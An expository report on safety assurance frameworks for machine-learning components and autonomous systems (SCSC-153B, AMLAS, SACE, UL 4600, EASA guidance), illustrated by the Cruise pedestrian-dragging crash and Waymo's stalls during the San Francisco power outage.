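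Simulation can supply further evidence. Developers may test a vehicle's software on artificial scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs on real roads, or replay recorded trips with a new software version. Replaying trips reduces the need to collect evidence again after each update. But the results depend on the quality of the scenarios and the models of sensor errors, and the other drivers in a recording cannot react when the new software behaves differently. Accident data are also scarce for the worst outcomes, which makes the weights uncertain.

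### Reusing a certified part

Separate standards are also a drawback when a manufacturer wants to use a certified part in another industry. One motive for doing so is that car production lowers the price of parts. A table in Steiner's talk listed a lidar sensor at $60,000 to $80,000 in 2010–12 and at $150 to $500 in 2025, though he generated the table with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, so the figures are rough at best. Another motive is shortages. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some manufacturers could not obtain critical components and might have used equivalents from other industries.

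According to the article on A3, much of the work carries over in such a transfer, including careful requirements management, failure analysis and independent review, but the integrity level does not. A supplier should expect a formal gap analysis and perhaps new evidence about the architecture, further safety analyses and renewed validation. The paperwork may also need restructuring, because US car makers certify themselves and keep their safety case internally, while machine builders in Europe compile a technical file for the CE marking. Three employees of Reynolds & Moore, a consultancy that sells this kind of analysis, wrote the article, and they do not give a price for the analysis.

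Their example is a lidar developed for machinery that moves at up to 2 metres per second. They advise against using it in a road application that reaches 67 metres per second, about 240 kilometres per hour. By a rough calculation, a machine moving at 2 metres per second stops within 1 metre if it slows by 2 metres per second each second, while a car at 67 metres per second needs about 280 metres even if it brakes four times as hard. A sensor with a range of 30 metres could therefore be excellent in a warehouse and useless on a motorway, with no defect in its hardware or software.

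ISO 26262 has a procedure for developing a part whose final use the supplier does not know. It calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a context, writes the assumptions down and develops the part to meet safety requirements that follow from them. A lidar supplier might assume a top speed, a mounting height, a range of temperatures, a braking distance and an ASIL. The company that installs the sensor must then check each assumption against the actual vehicle. If an assumption is false, the company must change the vehicle or the part, or show that the difference is harmless.

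In Jackson's notation, the supplier proves a requirement from a specification S and an assumed environment E. The installer has to show that the real environment satisfies E and that the requirement is sufficient for the new vehicle. So the supplier can finish most of the work without naming an application, but still has to describe one. The same method can justify using car parts in machines, provided that the assumptions cover how machines differ from cars. IEC experts have worked on a technical report, IEC TR 61508-6-1, on how to treat hardware and software developed to ISO 26262 under IEC 61508.

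Some assumptions are easy to overlook because they are always true in the original industry. Steiner gave radiation as an example of a challenge that distinguishes space and aviation vehicles from cars. A chip that has been very reliable in cars might suffer frequent memory errors in orbit, and a supplier of car parts would have had little reason to mention this risk.

For an ML component, the list of assumptions must also cover the people and objects in front of the sensor. Suppose a supplier has trained a person detector on street pictures of pedestrians, most of them upright and fully visible. In a warehouse, workers crouch between shelves and carry boxes that hide their upper bodies. The supplier can record "people stand or walk upright" as an assumption, and the installer can check that assumption against pictures from the warehouse. But neither can be sure they have listed every feature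 of the street pictures that the network depends on.

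## Assurance guidance written for every domain, and aviation's own version

IEC 61508 gives developers a way to choose a failure rate, but little help with a component that has learned its behaviour from pictures. Since 2019, safety engineers have published guidance for all industries on such components and the systems that contain them. Some of these engineers belong to a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators. They write on the club's web page *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* that domains differ in their details and standards, but many of the underlying challenges appear similar. The group therefore thinks common approaches to the core problems will probably be possible, although IFIP Working Group 10.4 came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

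### Five principles for safety-critical software

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew a handful of principles from existing standards and good practice, and called them "constant across domains and across projects". Engineers know them as the "4+1" principles, because the last one governs how thoroughly to apply the other four:

- Engineers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the hazards of the system.
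- They preserve the intent of these requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
- The software satisfies the requirements.
- Engineers identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour of the software.
- Their confidence in all this is in proportion to the software's contribution to the system's risk.

These principles are more than shared vocabulary, because a project can violate any of them. For example, the braking software of the airliner at Warsaw complied with the third principle, but its designers had not met the first.

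In a follow-up paper, *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (2013), the same three engineers made the slightly weaker claim that the principles are common across "most" domains. The principles had held across industries, but they had to change for machine learning (ML). *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) recounts how a 2017 symposium paper revised them. The original second principle presupposes a chain of increasingly detailed written requirements, which for an ML component stops at the training data. The revised version requires only that the detailed design embody the intent of the safety requirements. The 2017 paper also added a principle that developers of software whose behaviour nobody can predict at design time should consider how its adaptations will affect its surroundings.

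### Forty-four objectives for any autonomous system

The club's 2022 document, SCSC-153B, aims to be "pan-domain". It replaces the handful of principles with 44 objectives, sorted into three levels.

| Level | Subject | In a self-driving car | In a program for medical diagnosis | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | What the finished system should do, and its effects on its surroundings | The car | The program with its scanner and patient records | 14 |
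| Autonomy architecture | How the system tolerates faults in and around its learned parts | Checks on the sensors and on the planned route | Checks on the image; several classifiers instead of one | 11 |
| Computation | How a learned part turns an input into an output | Route planning | Sorting images into benign and malignant | 19 |

One platform objective requires developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for their own machine in its intended surroundings. The working group suggests analysing hazards by their outcome in the world (the vehicle stops too late) instead of by the action of a component (the brakes come on too late). Developers may also need to define a safe state in which they can leave the machine for a long time, and a way to reach it. For a retinal test, this might mean withholding the result and sending the patient to a specialist. The objective makes the developers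 of each application responsible for these definitions, which is consistent with the premise of IFIP Working Group 10.4 that nobody can define failure for all applications.

At the architecture level, the system must detect and tolerate inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. The simplest method in SCSC-153B is to store the lowest and highest value of each feature in the development data and flag any input outside these limits. Suppose the developers of the delivery robot recorded temperature and wetness, with data on dry ground from −5 to 30 °C and on wet ground from 5 to 30 °C. The check accepts wet ground at −5 °C because each value is within its limits, although the data include no icy ground. The working group points out this weakness and notes that the check may also reject a harmless input just outside the limits. Developers can instead measure the distance to the nearest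 training example, train a second model to recognise unfamiliar inputs, or train several models and flag any input for which their predictions are uncertain. They still have to choose a threshold, and the group says that whether false alarms or missed anomalies matter more depends on the application.

The system must then respond to the strange input. It can reuse the last good value, take a value from another sensor, declare the result invalid, or replace the input with the closest familiar one. The last option might be acceptable for a robot that receives a slightly odd distance reading, but a retinal test that did this would base its diagnosis on a photograph of someone else's eye.

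A related objective is that the system tolerates incorrect outputs. The group expects even the best ML component to make errors orders of magnitude more often than traditional safety-critical software. It describes three remedies: a conventional checker that makes the component try again, several components that vote, and a simple conventional channel that takes over when the learned one goes wrong. A developer who connects a neural network directly to the brakes or the drug pump without any of these remedies or an equivalent has not met the objective in any industry.

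It is harder to tell whether other objectives have been met, because they depend on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". The club says that it uses these terms "occasionally" to keep the guidance widely applicable, and expects users to describe and justify their own interpretation. Twelve of the 44 objectives contain one of the two words or a similar one. "The test environment is appropriate", for example, could mean a simulated street for a robotaxi and a set of photographs from the clinic's own cameras for a retinal test. The objective applies to both because it lets the developer decide what counts as appropriate, but the developer also has an interest in passing. Its value therefore depends on whether an independent reviewer reads the justification and can reject it.

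Tailoring SCSC-153B takes work even for a low-risk product. The working group considers every objective relevant at every level of criticality, so developers may reduce the effort and evidence for an objective but may not drop it. If they leave out a technique that could plausibly have raised confidence, they should record and justify the omission.

In 2022 the group wrote that its objectives were much better justified in theory than in practice, and it did not consider them proven through use. Several projects had applied the previous version by then, and their experience led the group to delete one platform objective as redundant. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps the same aim and explanation of "appropriate". The club moved its comparisons with other guidance to a supporting document (2024) and will not update them. It said the comparisons were there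 to establish confidence in the objectives and had done so.

### From a pedestrian crossing to five pixels

Researchers at the University of York chose to describe a process. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, take developers of an ML component through six stages:

1. Scoping: developers work out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component.
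2. Safety requirements: they translate these into requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness, meaning its ability to cope with inputs that differ from the training data.
3. Data management: they specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and gather separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Model learning: they train the model and test it against the requirements.
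5. Verification: they test it again on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment: they show that the results still hold on the real hardware inside the real system.

At each stage, developers also fill in a safety argument template, and the completed arguments form the component's safety case. AMLAS illustrates the process with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

| Stage | Requirement on the component | What the application supplied |
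|---|---|---|
| 1 | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position | The hazard, the distance and the risk that people accept |
| 2, first translation | Draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit | The system's architecture, in which other software uses the boxes |
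| 2, performance | Locate the pedestrian within 5 pixels in each frame; identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 | The camera, the area to watch and the errors that the rest of the car can absorb |
| 2, robustness | Perform as required in the lighting that the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose | The range of lighting on the car's routes; how people stand and move |
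| 3 | Use pictures from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights and by street lighting, with the camera placed as on the car | The roads, the hours of operation and the design of the vehicle |

Hawkins and colleagues offer the figures as examples and do not derive them, but simple arithmetic shows how much each depends on unstated assumptions. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 21 metres from 50 kilometres per hour and about 69 metres from 100 kilometres per hour. Identification at 50 metres is therefore early enough on a city street but too late on a fast road.

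The size of a 5-pixel error in metres depends on the lens. A sideways error in metres equals the error in pixels times the distance in metres, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. At 50 metres, a 5-pixel error is 5 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.25 metres for a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 0.63 metres for a wide-angle lens of 400 pixels. Another example in AMLAS requires the estimated position of pedestrians to be within 50 centimetres of their true position. With a 5-pixel error at 50 metres, only the first camera would meet that limit.

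The accuracy figure of 0.93 is the least clear. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right, including correct reports that nobody is there. If only one picture in 20 contains a person, a component that never reports anybody is right 95 per cent of the time and passes. If the figure instead means the share of people whom the component finds, it may miss 7 out of 100 people in any one frame. For this sort of reason, Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure. They add that equally frequent errors can differ in how dangerous they are. For a car, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less of a problem than misreading it as 70.

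The application supplied every number and noun in the table, while the general method required developers to have such numbers, to state robustness as well as performance, and to trace each figure back to a hazard. A medical example in the guidance shows why such general requirements are useful. DeepMind reported very accurate predictions of acute kidney failure from a model whose training data came mostly (93.6 per cent) from men, although doctors would use it for women too. The AMLAS rule that data must be balanced mentions neither kidneys nor sex, but developers who followed it would have had to ask which groups of patients were underrepresented in the data.

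Engineers have applied AMLAS to more than cars. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) reports its use on a satellite that detects wildfires, where an error in a fire's reported size or location could endanger firefighters. Another team, which included none of AMLAS's developers, used it for an emergency brake that protects pedestrians. In healthcare, a team applied it to the AI Clinician, which supports doctors' decisions on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

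The sepsis case is a useful test of AMLAS, which was initially for components embedded in machines. A decision-support program affects patients only through the doctor who reads its advice. Under the AMLAS guidance on cancer screening, developers must record how closely an independent clinician checks the output, because this affects what they should require of the ML component. The same model could therefore need stricter requirements in a hospital where nobody has time to check. McDermid and colleagues call the healthcare application successful, but they include five of the six people who wrote AMLAS.

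### Whole systems: SACE and UL 4600

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, and SACE, a companion method from the same university, shows how to obtain them. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concept for the whole machine. Over eight stages, developers define where it will operate, find hazardous scenarios, describe how it should stay safe in them, derive safety requirements, check the design, deal with hazardous failures, prepare for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result.

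The stage on operation outside the intended conditions covers the frosty pavement. If developers declare ice outside the delivery robot's ODD, they must still show that the robot recognises the boundary and follows a strategy for keeping the risk low once it has crossed it. Like the rule on tolerating wrong outputs, this is a substantive requirement that applies to every autonomous machine.

SACE is explicit about the limits of its generality. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that might be physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home, but would present different hazards and need different precautions. The safety case must claim that the robot is "sufficiently safe", and SACE assumes that somebody has already defined this phrase acceptably. Hawkins and colleagues do not supply a definition because the tolerable risk for an autonomous machine may differ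 from that for an equivalent conventional one, new risks have to be weighed against new benefits, and ethical, legal and sector-specific considerations also apply. The newest version of SACE, from July 2026, still leaves it to others to fill in the requirement template's blank for acceptable frequency and severity.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 as a standard for evaluating autonomous products across domains. Like SACE, it centres on the safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that safety cases have since become best practice for autonomous vehicles. They describe UL 4600 as guidance on building a vehicle's safety case, so at least for these users, its wide scope has mattered less than its fit with one industry.

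### Human eyesight as a yardstick

All these methods leave the developer to set the robustness figures. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes a way to measure them, based on the principle that a vision component should tolerate the image changes that people tolerate.

The procedure begins with a vision task, such as recognising cars, and a safety-related change to the image, such as added fog. A metric measures how much the image has visibly changed, whatever settings produced the change. Human participants then try to recognise objects in the altered images, and their results give an estimate of the range of change within which human performance does not suffer. An automated step converts this range into a requirement that a computer can check. In outline, the component must perform reliably on altered images wherever v ≤ c, where v is the visible change and c is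 the largest change that does not worsen human performance.

This requirement still needs a context, although it looks as if every application could share it as written. The value of c depends on the task and the kind of change, and developers must select both to suit the application. For example, a robotaxi has to cope with fog, and a retinal camera with eyes that move during the exposure. The choice of participants is also open. Nearly any adult can recognise a car in mist, but only a trained reader can judge a blurred retinal image, and the two groups would tolerate different amounts of blur.

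The proposal is therefore a template with a procedure for filling in a blank. Two teams that agreed on the task, the change and the participants should obtain similar values of c, but they might set very different requirements if each had to interpret "appropriate" for itself. The procedure does not establish that human performance is safe enough. Drivers slow down when they can no longer see through fog, and a car whose vision fails at the same point needs a separate requirement to slow down.

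### When is the evidence enough?

Developers who follow all this guidance still cannot be sure that they have complied. McDermid and colleagues wrote that generic frameworks, including the club's objectives, "generally fall short of objective criteria" for compliance. They made the same criticism of their own SACE and AMLAS, which do not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs.

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) identifies a gap one step earlier. Neither SACE nor AMLAS gives detailed guidance on how to write clear safety requirements for an ML component, how to judge them, or how to demonstrate their link to the requirements on the whole system. Hawkins is an author of both methods, so the paper is partly self-criticism. The survey also shows that precise-looking figures can be unreliable. In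 one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. If labels of pedestrians were anywhere near as unstable, an accuracy of 0.93 would partly measure the labellers' habits.

Some of the missing criteria cannot be general, such as a pass mark of 0.93, which presupposes a particular crossing, camera and car. But a criterion for the strength of evidence need not name an application. Suppose a component must be right on 93 per cent of images and scores 95 per cent in a test. For n independent test images, the probability that the score exceeds the true accuracy by d or more is at most e^(−2nd²). With d = 0.02, this bound falls to 5 per cent when n reaches about 3,745. A generic standard could require developers to demonstrate each required figure with 95 per cent confidence on independent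 data, and an assessor could reject a 500-image test with the same margin whether it concerned retinas or robot arms. The assessor would still need knowledge of the application to judge whether the images were independent and typical of real use, which thousands of frames from one drive down one street are not.

When each sector sets its own rules, McDermid and colleagues expect the localized regulations to bring expense and complexity for both developers and regulators, and they call for urgent work on a consensus. Regulators have begun to talk to each other. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports on a workshop at the University of Manchester on 2 September 2024, where representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies from different sectors discussed the challenges. Because the workshop was a one-day discussion among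 specialists from only six bodies, it can't be read as a survey of what regulators require.

### Aviation's version

Much of the cross-domain guidance derives from aviation. Hawkins and colleagues modelled the safety process around SACE partly on ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. The club's voting architecture follows the redundant computers used in aircraft, and its advice on data-processing software borrows the aviation practice of qualifying development tools according to the harm their errors could cause.

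Aviation also has its own guidance for ML, in which a regulator can say what "appropriate" means. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on ML in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human (level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (level 2), but not the more advanced automation of level 3. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Among other things, applicants should provide numerical bounds on how far a model's performance may drop between the development data and new data. This is the same kind of criterion as the calculation with 3,745 images, and it is more definite than anything in the club's objectives.

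EASA could be more specific partly because it covered only levels 1 and 2. This left out the machines that most concerned IFIP Working Group 10.4, those that act with the least human involvement, such as the robotaxi and the delivery robot, which have no pilot to share the work with.

Aviation itself includes many applications. One network might keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway, another might help an air traffic controller, and a third might predict when an engine needs maintenance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it accounted for these differences by dividing the work into two proposals. The first sets out a general framework, and the second is meant to apply it to the individual branches of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have been jointly developing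 an industry process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to go with such rules.

Automated driving is adopting some of aviation's methods. According to the University of Warwick's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2024), lessons from aviation have contributed to better safety management systems and to guidance on qualifying simulators. Both form part of the work on secondary legislation under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act and on the United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. A rule that developers must show how well a simulator matches reality can apply unchanged to cars, but what the simulator has to reproduce, such as rain, cyclists and road markings, must be specified for the road.

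## Robotaxis: what counts as failure, and when stopping is safe

General guidance on autonomous systems often includes the rule that a machine should enter a safe state after a fault, which seems to make sense without naming the application. For a car, the obvious safe state is standing still. Engineers of automated vehicles call the result of such a stop a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE International. It means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. As Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

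Two events in San Francisco show how much the rule leaves undecided. In October 2023 a robotaxi stopped, then moved off again to find a better place to stop, and dragged a woman along the road. In December 2025 robotaxis stood still during a power cut and delayed fire crews and an ambulance.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

The robotaxi in the first event belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the event with a California regulator: a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a law firm's review of Cruise's dealings with officials.

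At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her back in front of the robotaxi. Exponent timed the events from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
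|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane. The car is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
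| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The wrong classification came from the car's lidar, which just before the impact detected only one raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The collision software inferred the point of impact from the last known positions of nearby objects, so it placed the woman beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The software ranked a side collision as less severe and was programmed to respond by stopping the car in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on.

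Pulling over followed a reasonable general rule and still harmed someone. If a van had scraped the robotaxi's door, leaving the traffic lane would have protected any passengers and the drivers behind. But the rule assumes that nobody is under the car. In Jackson's notation, that assumption was a false statement in E, the description of the environment, and the car carried out its specification.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the event, so a rule that applies only "on a fault" would not have covered the pullover. Such a rule did apply four seconds later, but only by mistake. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, the wheels slipped, and the software misread the odd wheel rotation as a mechanical malfunction and stopped the car. This limited her injuries. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100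 feet.

Koopman proposes a more demanding rule, under which a car must not move again after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the woman survived her severe injuries and adds that a safety driver could also have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design that let the car move so quickly, but he has no internal documents to support this.

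Cruise paid for both reports, supplied Exponent's data and redacted parts of the analysis, which weakens the reports as evidence. Koopman advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. These objections cast more doubt on the reports' account of the company's conduct than on the sequence of events above, because the misclassification, the map error and the dragging all damage Cruise, which had little reason to invent them.

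### When the stopped cars were the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city (Goytia, 2025, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, the city's main operator, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, however, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and it waits for the answer.

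In response to the state regulator's questions, Waymo (2026) wrote that this procedure caused no notable problems for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded the usual number, answers took longer, and some cars remained at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Each of these waiting cars was following a cautious rule and had not broken down. The trouble arose because so many followed the rule at the same time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 800 cars each drive for four minutes between dark junctions and ask for confirmation at every one, and 50 remote assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request. The assistants can release 150 cars a minute. That keeps 600 cars driving, since 600 cars make 150 requests a minute, and leaves the other 200 standing at junctions. If the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 without hiring more assistants,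 600 cars are still driving and 1,000 are standing. A test with a single car would show only a 20-second pause.

Nobody has an exact count of how often this happened. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

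City records probably err in the other direction, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports about robotaxis. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them affected the fire department:

- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a robotaxi to make room for more crews.
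- A robotaxi blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire.
- A disabled robotaxi stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, and the dispatchers spent most of that time on hold.

A taxi that will not move is unavailable to its passenger, which is usually no more than a nuisance, but it endangers a patient who needs the ambulance stuck behind it. The 2004 taxonomy's definition of safety covers a system's surroundings as well as its users, so it includes this danger even though the patient never used the taxi and the taxi hit nobody. Availability therefore affects safety when other people need the space a machine occupies.

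The outage also shows that the usual description of a safe state lacks limits on how long a machine may stay in it and how many machines may be in it at once. A robotaxi can wait at a junction for 20 seconds without much harm, but not for 40 minutes in front of an ambulance. A dozen waiting cars may block a street that one would leave passable. Developers should therefore state both limits. A rule for every industry could require them to do so, but it could not set the permitted times and numbers. These limits matter most in a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes an earthquake, flood or fire in which hundreds of stopped robotaxis get in the way of rescuers.

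### Wait for a person, or drive on?

After the Cruise collision, Koopman recommended that a car wait for a human before moving, whereas Waymo responded to the power cut by making its cars wait less. It introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests, and added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. The company said its update would let the cars cross such junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive.

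A car that may have hit someone benefits greatly from a human's second opinion, while a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out can usually follow the rule for four-way stops. A general instruction to consult a human whenever the software is uncertain would therefore have helped in 2023 but made the jam worse in 2025.

Remote staff can also be wrong. The Czech news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* (Volny.centrum.cz) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and consulted a remote worker, then drove past the bus after the worker gave it incorrect information.

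Austin also provided a clearer example than the power cut of how much one stationary car can matter, because there was no blackout to overload the remote staff. Early on 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked the street in front of an ambulance heading to a shooting in which three people died and 15 were injured. The ambulance had to take another route, and a police officer eventually drove the car into a garage. The Czech report does not say whether the detour affected any of the victims.

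Making cars move more readily can also cause problems. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes police holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, and officers had to close the gap. The car should have stayed put for as long as the police wanted.

### How long a machine must keep working

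Car designers rely on stopping as a last resort. Cruise ranked malfunctions on a scale of five degraded states:

1. With a harmless malfunction, the car continues its shift.
2. With a malfunction that it can tolerate, it completes its trip and returns to the depot.
3. With reduced driving performance, it pulls over at the side of the road.
4. After a partial loss of its main driving functions, it slows gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as intersections.
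5. After a total loss of those functions, it stops quickly in its lane.

As a robotaxi loses more of its functions, it has less choice about where to stop, and in the worst case it may stop in front of a fire station.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of the fifth state, because it must keep flying until it reaches a runway. Some twin-engine airliners are allowed to fly routes that take them three hours from the nearest suitable airport, so the systems they need for flight must keep working for at least that long after an engine fails. Engineers call such a design fail-operational, as opposed to a fail-safe design, which can shut down into a safe state.

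Road vehicles need a little of both. Suppose a robotaxi develops a fault as it enters a junction 25 metres wide. At 10 kilometres per hour, it needs nine seconds of steering, power and braking to get across. The airliner needs its systems for 1,200 times as long, which is why aircraft carry so much more redundant equipment. But nine seconds are enough only if nobody needs the car to move again. If it stops on an ambulance route, it must still be able to move out of the way when asked, perhaps an hour later, or somebody must be close enough to move it.

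The general rule "enter a safe state" therefore means different things in different industries. To follow it, an aircraft designer has to preserve the ability to fly and land, while a car designer has to make sure the car can stop in an acceptable place and has some way of leaving it.

### Whom the car has to serve

Several definitions of failure are in use for road vehicles, so naming the application has not settled what counts as failure. The same event can be a failure under one definition but not under another, mainly because the definitions differ on whom the vehicle serves.

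IFIP Working Group 10.4's severity scale runs from contact to death and covers passengers and anyone the vehicle hits. On this scale, the Cruise collision was a serious failure, but the 40-minute delay to the ambulance does not count as a failure because the robotaxi touched nothing.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because accident averages include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It serves all road users, who may expect a robotaxi to drive as well as a good driver would.

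The Cruise collision shows how this standard would work. Exponent estimated that a driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to an expected hazard, and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop from the robotaxi's speed. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, so a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. By this standard, the first impact was not a failure, but the dragging was, because, as Exponent concedes, an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

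Koopman is less willing to excuse the first impact. A computer does not need a second to react, and by Exponent's own calculation the car could have avoided the woman completely if it had commanded the brakes the moment she landed. It had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a careful driver who did so might have been further back, or moving more slowly, when the Nissan hit her.

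Under a driver-based standard, somebody therefore has to decide which moment to judge, and whether a machine that can react faster than a human should have to do so. Koopman's criticism of the approach to the crosswalk is persuasive because an ordinary traffic rule supports it. His point about reaction time goes beyond the British wording, which requires equivalence with a human and would allow a slower response than the machine is capable of.

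The United Nations regulation of June 2026 on automated driving systems leaves much of this decision to the manufacturer's safety case. The decision therefore largely serves the people whose risks the manufacturer has analysed, plus any others the approval authority insists on adding. A safety case could include the patient in the ambulance, but a manufacturer that considers only collisions might leave that patient out.

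American authorities have begun to treat cities and their emergency services as parties whose needs a driverless car must meet. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas will require operators to hold a licence and prepare emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

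California has gone further by setting time limits. According to the Czech report, rules in force since 1 July 2026 require a company to respond to emergency services within 30 seconds and to get its cars out of a closed-off area within two minutes of an order. A later law, Senate Bill 1246, creates local penalties for companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. According to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, this law also requires companies to provide technicians who can attend in person, and it does not take effect until 1 July 2028.

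These limits are easy to check but somewhat arbitrary. The ambulance delay of 40 minutes during the power cut would have exceeded the 30-minute limit. The city's account of the robotaxi that blocked the fire crew establishes only that a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after reporting it, so that case might have fallen within the limit, even though ten minutes is a long time at a fire.

| Definition | Who counts as served | First impact by the robotaxi | Dragging | Ambulance delayed by 40 minutes |
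|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity scale, from contact to death | Passengers and anyone the car hits | Failure | Failure | No failure |
| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Passengers and other road users, on average | One crash | Part of the same crash | Not counted |
| Careful and competent driver | All road users | Disputed | Failure | Failure, if such a driver would have moved aside |
| California's 30-minute limit | Emergency services and the people who need them | No failure | No failure | Failure |

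### What crash rates can show

Comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers avoids the argument over which individual moments count as failures. A fair comparison needs the distance the fleet has driven, a human baseline from similar roads, and the same definition of a crash for both.

Waymo's researchers published such a comparison in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, and took its baseline from human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, which is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. But serious crashes are rare, so the percentage depends on a small number of events, and the distance is much too short to establish the rate of deaths. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, so any human baseline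 is partly an estimate. Waymo was evaluating its own product, although it published its method.

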